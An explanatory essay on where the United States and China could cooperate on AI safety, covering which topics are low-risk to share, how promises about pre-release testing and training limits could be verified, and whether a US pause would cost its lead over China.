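Governments can share some safety work without helping a rival much. The 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses each area by whether joint work could speed up harmful capabilities, help the rival, expose secrets or allow deliberate harm. It finds verification research and shared protocols especially suitable. Verification research develops ways to check that a developer or state is doing what it promised, and shared protocols are agreed procedures for handling AI safely.

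Applying the same criteria to other topics gives a rough order:

| Topic | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and forms for incident reports | Very little | Low |
| Protocols, such as how to contain an agent during tests | Better management of its labs | Low |
| Tools for checking promises | Knowledge of how to evade them | Low to moderate |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Ideas about what to build and how to draw it out of a model | Moderate to high |
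| Methods for training dependable behaviour | Better products and better weapons | High |

The risk depends on how much detail is shared as well as on the topic. For example, a government could tell a rival that it tests whether models help people make biological weapons, but not share the test questions. Those questions might amount to a list of the hardest steps in making such a weapon.

A January 2025 commentary from RAND, an American research organisation, is more cautious. It warns that technical help with safety may strengthen a competitor and favours non-technical exchange. Under this approach, the two governments could compare their rules, explain their concerns and agree on whom to call in a crisis, but their engineers would not work together to make models safer.

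This advice is sensible for training methods, given their military uses, but less convincing for verification. Although non-technical talks can produce a promise, engineers have to work out how to check it, and each side would have to examine the tools before trusting them. A government that rules out all technical work can only make agreements that rely entirely on the other side's word.

Another 2025 study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents to find subjects on which the two countries already agree. It found overlapping concerns about whether systems are reliable and whether outsiders can understand how algorithms work. These shared concerns make it easier to start talks, but they don't remove the risks of sharing solutions.

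Rules for testing models before release may be a better place to begin. Abiri suggests that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. China could explain its compulsory assessments of public AI products, which foreigners can already study. The United States has kept its testing framework secret, so its officials might have to tell Beijing more than they have told smaller American labs.

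Governments may also talk for reasons unrelated to accidents. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. Both sides therefore have a reason to attend, but also a reason to reveal little.

### Checking a promise

How much a government needs to see depends on what the other has promised.

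A promise to test models before release is the easiest to check. Inspectors would need to know that the developer ran the tests, reported the results honestly, and released the same model it had tested. The last is simple to check by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each model's weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different hash, so inspectors can tell whether the two models match without learning how either works. They would still need someone they trusted to watch the tests.

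The United States has an advantage here, because Americans can run their own tests on the many leading Chinese models with published weights. Chinese researchers can usually reach the best American models only through the developer's servers, where their tests may look like distillation. But Americans can't tell from published weights whether the developer tested the model before or after releasing it, or what it keeps for internal use.

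A promise to limit training requires much more. Each side would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for. Satellites can spot large data centres, and their power consumption gives a rough idea of their size. But from outside, a data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large hidden supply.

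Inspectors would not have to find every chip. Suppose a training run takes three months on all the chips a country has declared. A secret site with a tenth as many chips would need 30 months, which gives the other side time to find it. But that time shrinks as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every year, then two years later the secret site could train the same model in seven and a half months. An agreement would therefore need lower limits or stricter inspections over time.

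American export licences help Washington keep track of some of China's advanced chips, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in data centres abroad. But AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, the United States will have to count chips made in Chinese factories, which will probably require Beijing's permission.

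Amodei's proposed waiting period would be even harder to verify between states, because it limits how a developer uses its own model for research, which satellites can't detect. Within the United States, evaluators embedded in the labs could check for violations. Neither government is likely to let the other's nationals work inside its leading labs, but it might accept inspectors from a third country or a machine that reports only whether a rule has been broken. If they used a machine, each side would have to make sure it contained no hidden means of spying. Pakistan had a similar concern about American warhead locks, which it suspected contained a hidden switch.

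Military secrecy makes these problems worse. If an agreement covered only commercial labs, a government could move the forbidden work to a classified site. To rule that out, inspectors would have to enter military data centres. Governments would be very reluctant to allow this, because inspectors might learn which weapons a country was developing and where its defences were weak.

Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure that the other's labs do only civilian work. A promise to keep weapons under human control is probably the hardest to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launched cannot tell whether an officer or a program made the decision.

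Some agreements could work even with imperfect checks on compliance. The bargain Stafford and Trager describe between a leader and a laggard sometimes does, but the laggard receives technology in return, which Washington is not offering Beijing.

### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to pacing in the United States is that China would carry on and take the lead. Bessent raised a version of this objection after Shenzhen, saying American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing American leadership.

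Amodei accepts part of this, which is one reason he opposes a general pause and wants democracies to coordinate before they seek a global agreement. He has also long supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. Together, these positions amount to a plan to keep a lead over China and give up some of it to work on safety.

The evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 put the American lead at about six months. Suppose every American lab waited 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and each wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, two such waits would use up the whole lead.

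This is probably too pessimistic, because American labs could continue their research with older models during the wait. Chinese labs that learn from American models might also slow down if they had nothing new to copy. But American labs might still sell the new model during the wait, and Chinese developers could then distil it. The United States could keep its lead through a few short waits, but not through a long series of them unless China slowed down too or the Americans found other ways to stay ahead.

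People who think even this is too risky see the lead itself as protection, which makes sense for some dangers. For example, an American model that is six months ahead can find weaknesses in American software before a Chinese one does. But a lead protects a country from its own labs' mistakes only if it uses some of that time to work on safety, and racing to extend the lead may make an accident more likely.

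Other critics object that planning around a Chinese threat makes a joint slowdown harder to reach. Kot's description of how the two countries assume the worst about each other's technology supports this objection. China may see export controls and an agreement among democracies as an attempt to hold it back, and respond by working faster. The state-media account demands that China take a full part in discussions of AI, which conflicts with Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate first.

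The practical argument for Amodei's sequence is that American labs can begin to coordinate without waiting for Beijing, and the tools they build to check one another might later work between countries. But the longer the United States and its allies negotiate alone, the more the result will reflect their interests, and the less reason China will have to join.

The objection also assumes that China is the side unwilling to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This doesn't show that Xi would accept a limit. The country that is behind has more to gain if the country ahead slows down, and recommending coordination in general terms commits China to little. An offer to limit Chinese developers and let foreigners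 verify their compliance would be much better evidence. Neither government is publicly known to have made such an offer about its own developers, so each can still cite the other as its reason not to slow down.
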